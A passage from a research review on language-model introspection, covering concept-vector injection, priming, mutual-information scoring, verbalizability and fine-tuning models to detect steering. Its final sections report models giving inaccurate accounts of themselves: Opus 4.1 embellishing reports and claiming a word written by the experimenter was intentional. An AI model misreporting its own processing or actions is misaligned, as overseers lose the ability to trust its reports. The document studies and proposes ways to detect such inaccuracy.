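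In the third, Lederman and Mahowald primed the model by replacing its "Ok." before the trial with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." Control trials still produced no false positives. On injection trials, priming raised naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. They take this difference to show that naming and detection have different mechanisms. But a word already in the prompt is easy to guess, so the larger gain for naming isn't surprising. A mismatch control could measure this guessing by giving the model the word "Bread." and the vector for volcanoes. The rate at which it names bread would be the guess rate for primed words, and subtracting it would show how much priming helps the model identify a vector.

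Pearson-Vogel and colleagues come closest to showing that information about content survives. They asked the Qwen model to pick the earlier concept from a numbered list of nine, in a new order each time, so a leftover tendency to say "death" wouldn't directly favour the right number. They measured success by mutual information,

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where x is the concept they injected and y the model's choice. This corrects for habits automatically, because a model that always picks the same concept scores zero. A perfect score is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. At the best layer and with the best of 24 prompts, the model reached 1.66 bits. Random noise couldn't produce this, since the choice has to depend on the concept.

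However, the score was highest on prompts where detection was at chance, as the researchers admit. The model could apparently use the concept to pick a number without being able to say that anything had happened. Across prompts, detection correlated with identification in this model (r = 0.68), but not significantly in the two larger models they tested. In Gemma, resetting the gates cut detection by three quarters but lowered naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that detecting and naming are largely separate. The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that detection has no access to content.

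### Which concepts can a model report?

Results also vary widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Gemma detected the vector for trees on 97% of trials and the one for monuments on none. In the list of nine, the Qwen model identified programming 99.9% of the time but never cats or bread.

One possible reason is that some vectors are closer to words than others. Macar and colleagues define the verbalizability of a concept vector v_c as

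max_t v_c · W_U[t],

where t runs over ways of writing the concept's name as a single token ("Bread", "bread" and so on) and W_U[t] is the vector that the model uses to score that token at its output. A high value means that the concept vector would strongly promote its own name if the model converted it straight into words.

Across 419 concepts, verbalizability had a rank correlation of 0.605 with position along the mean-difference direction, which partly separates detected from undetected concepts. This is indirect evidence that models notice what they have words for, because position along that direction explains only 31% of the variation in detection rates. Macar and colleagues also tested alignment with the output vectors as an explanation of detection and rejected it. The verbalizability measure excludes any state without a one-token name, although a description would be most useful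 for those states.

### Training a model to report injections

Several results suggest that models detect more than they ordinarily report. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to make Gemma report injections and name the injected concept, and added it to the model's activations on every trial. On 100 concepts not used in training, the vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points, still without false positives. The trained vector is the same for every concept, like the bias vector in Pepper and colleagues' adapters, so it must make the model better at using or expressing what the injected vector supplies.

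Rivera and Africa, as described by Macar and colleagues, went further by fine-tuning the weights to detect steering. Their models reached 95.5% detection and 71.2% naming on new concepts, with no false positives. They also found that successive layers rotate different injected vectors towards one shared direction that signals detection. The naming result shows that a trained model can connect detection with content much better than an untrained one. But Singh and colleagues' objection to fine-tuning applies here, since training may have installed a new detector. A trained detector would also need the gaslight trials and the mismatch control, because it could learn to treat any out-of-place concept as an injection.

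### When the report is right and the story is made up

Even a successful reply usually contains more than detection and a name. After receiving a vector for constellations, Opus 4.1 reported a sudden awareness of Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly" in its processing. The vector may have represented only constellations in general, and the model may have added Orion from general knowledge. Lindsey says that only the detection and the basic identification can be verified in such replies, and that the rest, including the model's claims about its emotional response to some injections, may be embellishment.

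An injected state can also lead a model to give a false account of its own actions. Lindsey wrote "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply to an unrelated prompt, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. By default, the model called the word an accident. When he had also injected a bread vector into the activations before that reply, the model said the word was intentional. This second answer is false, because Lindsey wrote the word. But it still depends on an internal state in a sensible way, because the model appears to check whether it had been representing bread beforehand.

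Detecting such cases would require comparing the causes of the behaviour with the causes of the report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, do this for random preferences like those that Plunkett and colleagues gave to GPT-4o. They trained versions of Qwen3-32B that all made the right choices, but only some of which reported their preferences accurately. They then scored how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. Calculating this similarity doesn't require anyone to read the reports. In the bread experiment, one could similarly compare what made the model produce the word with what made it claim the word as its own. A low similarity would be a warning even if the explanation sounded reasonable.
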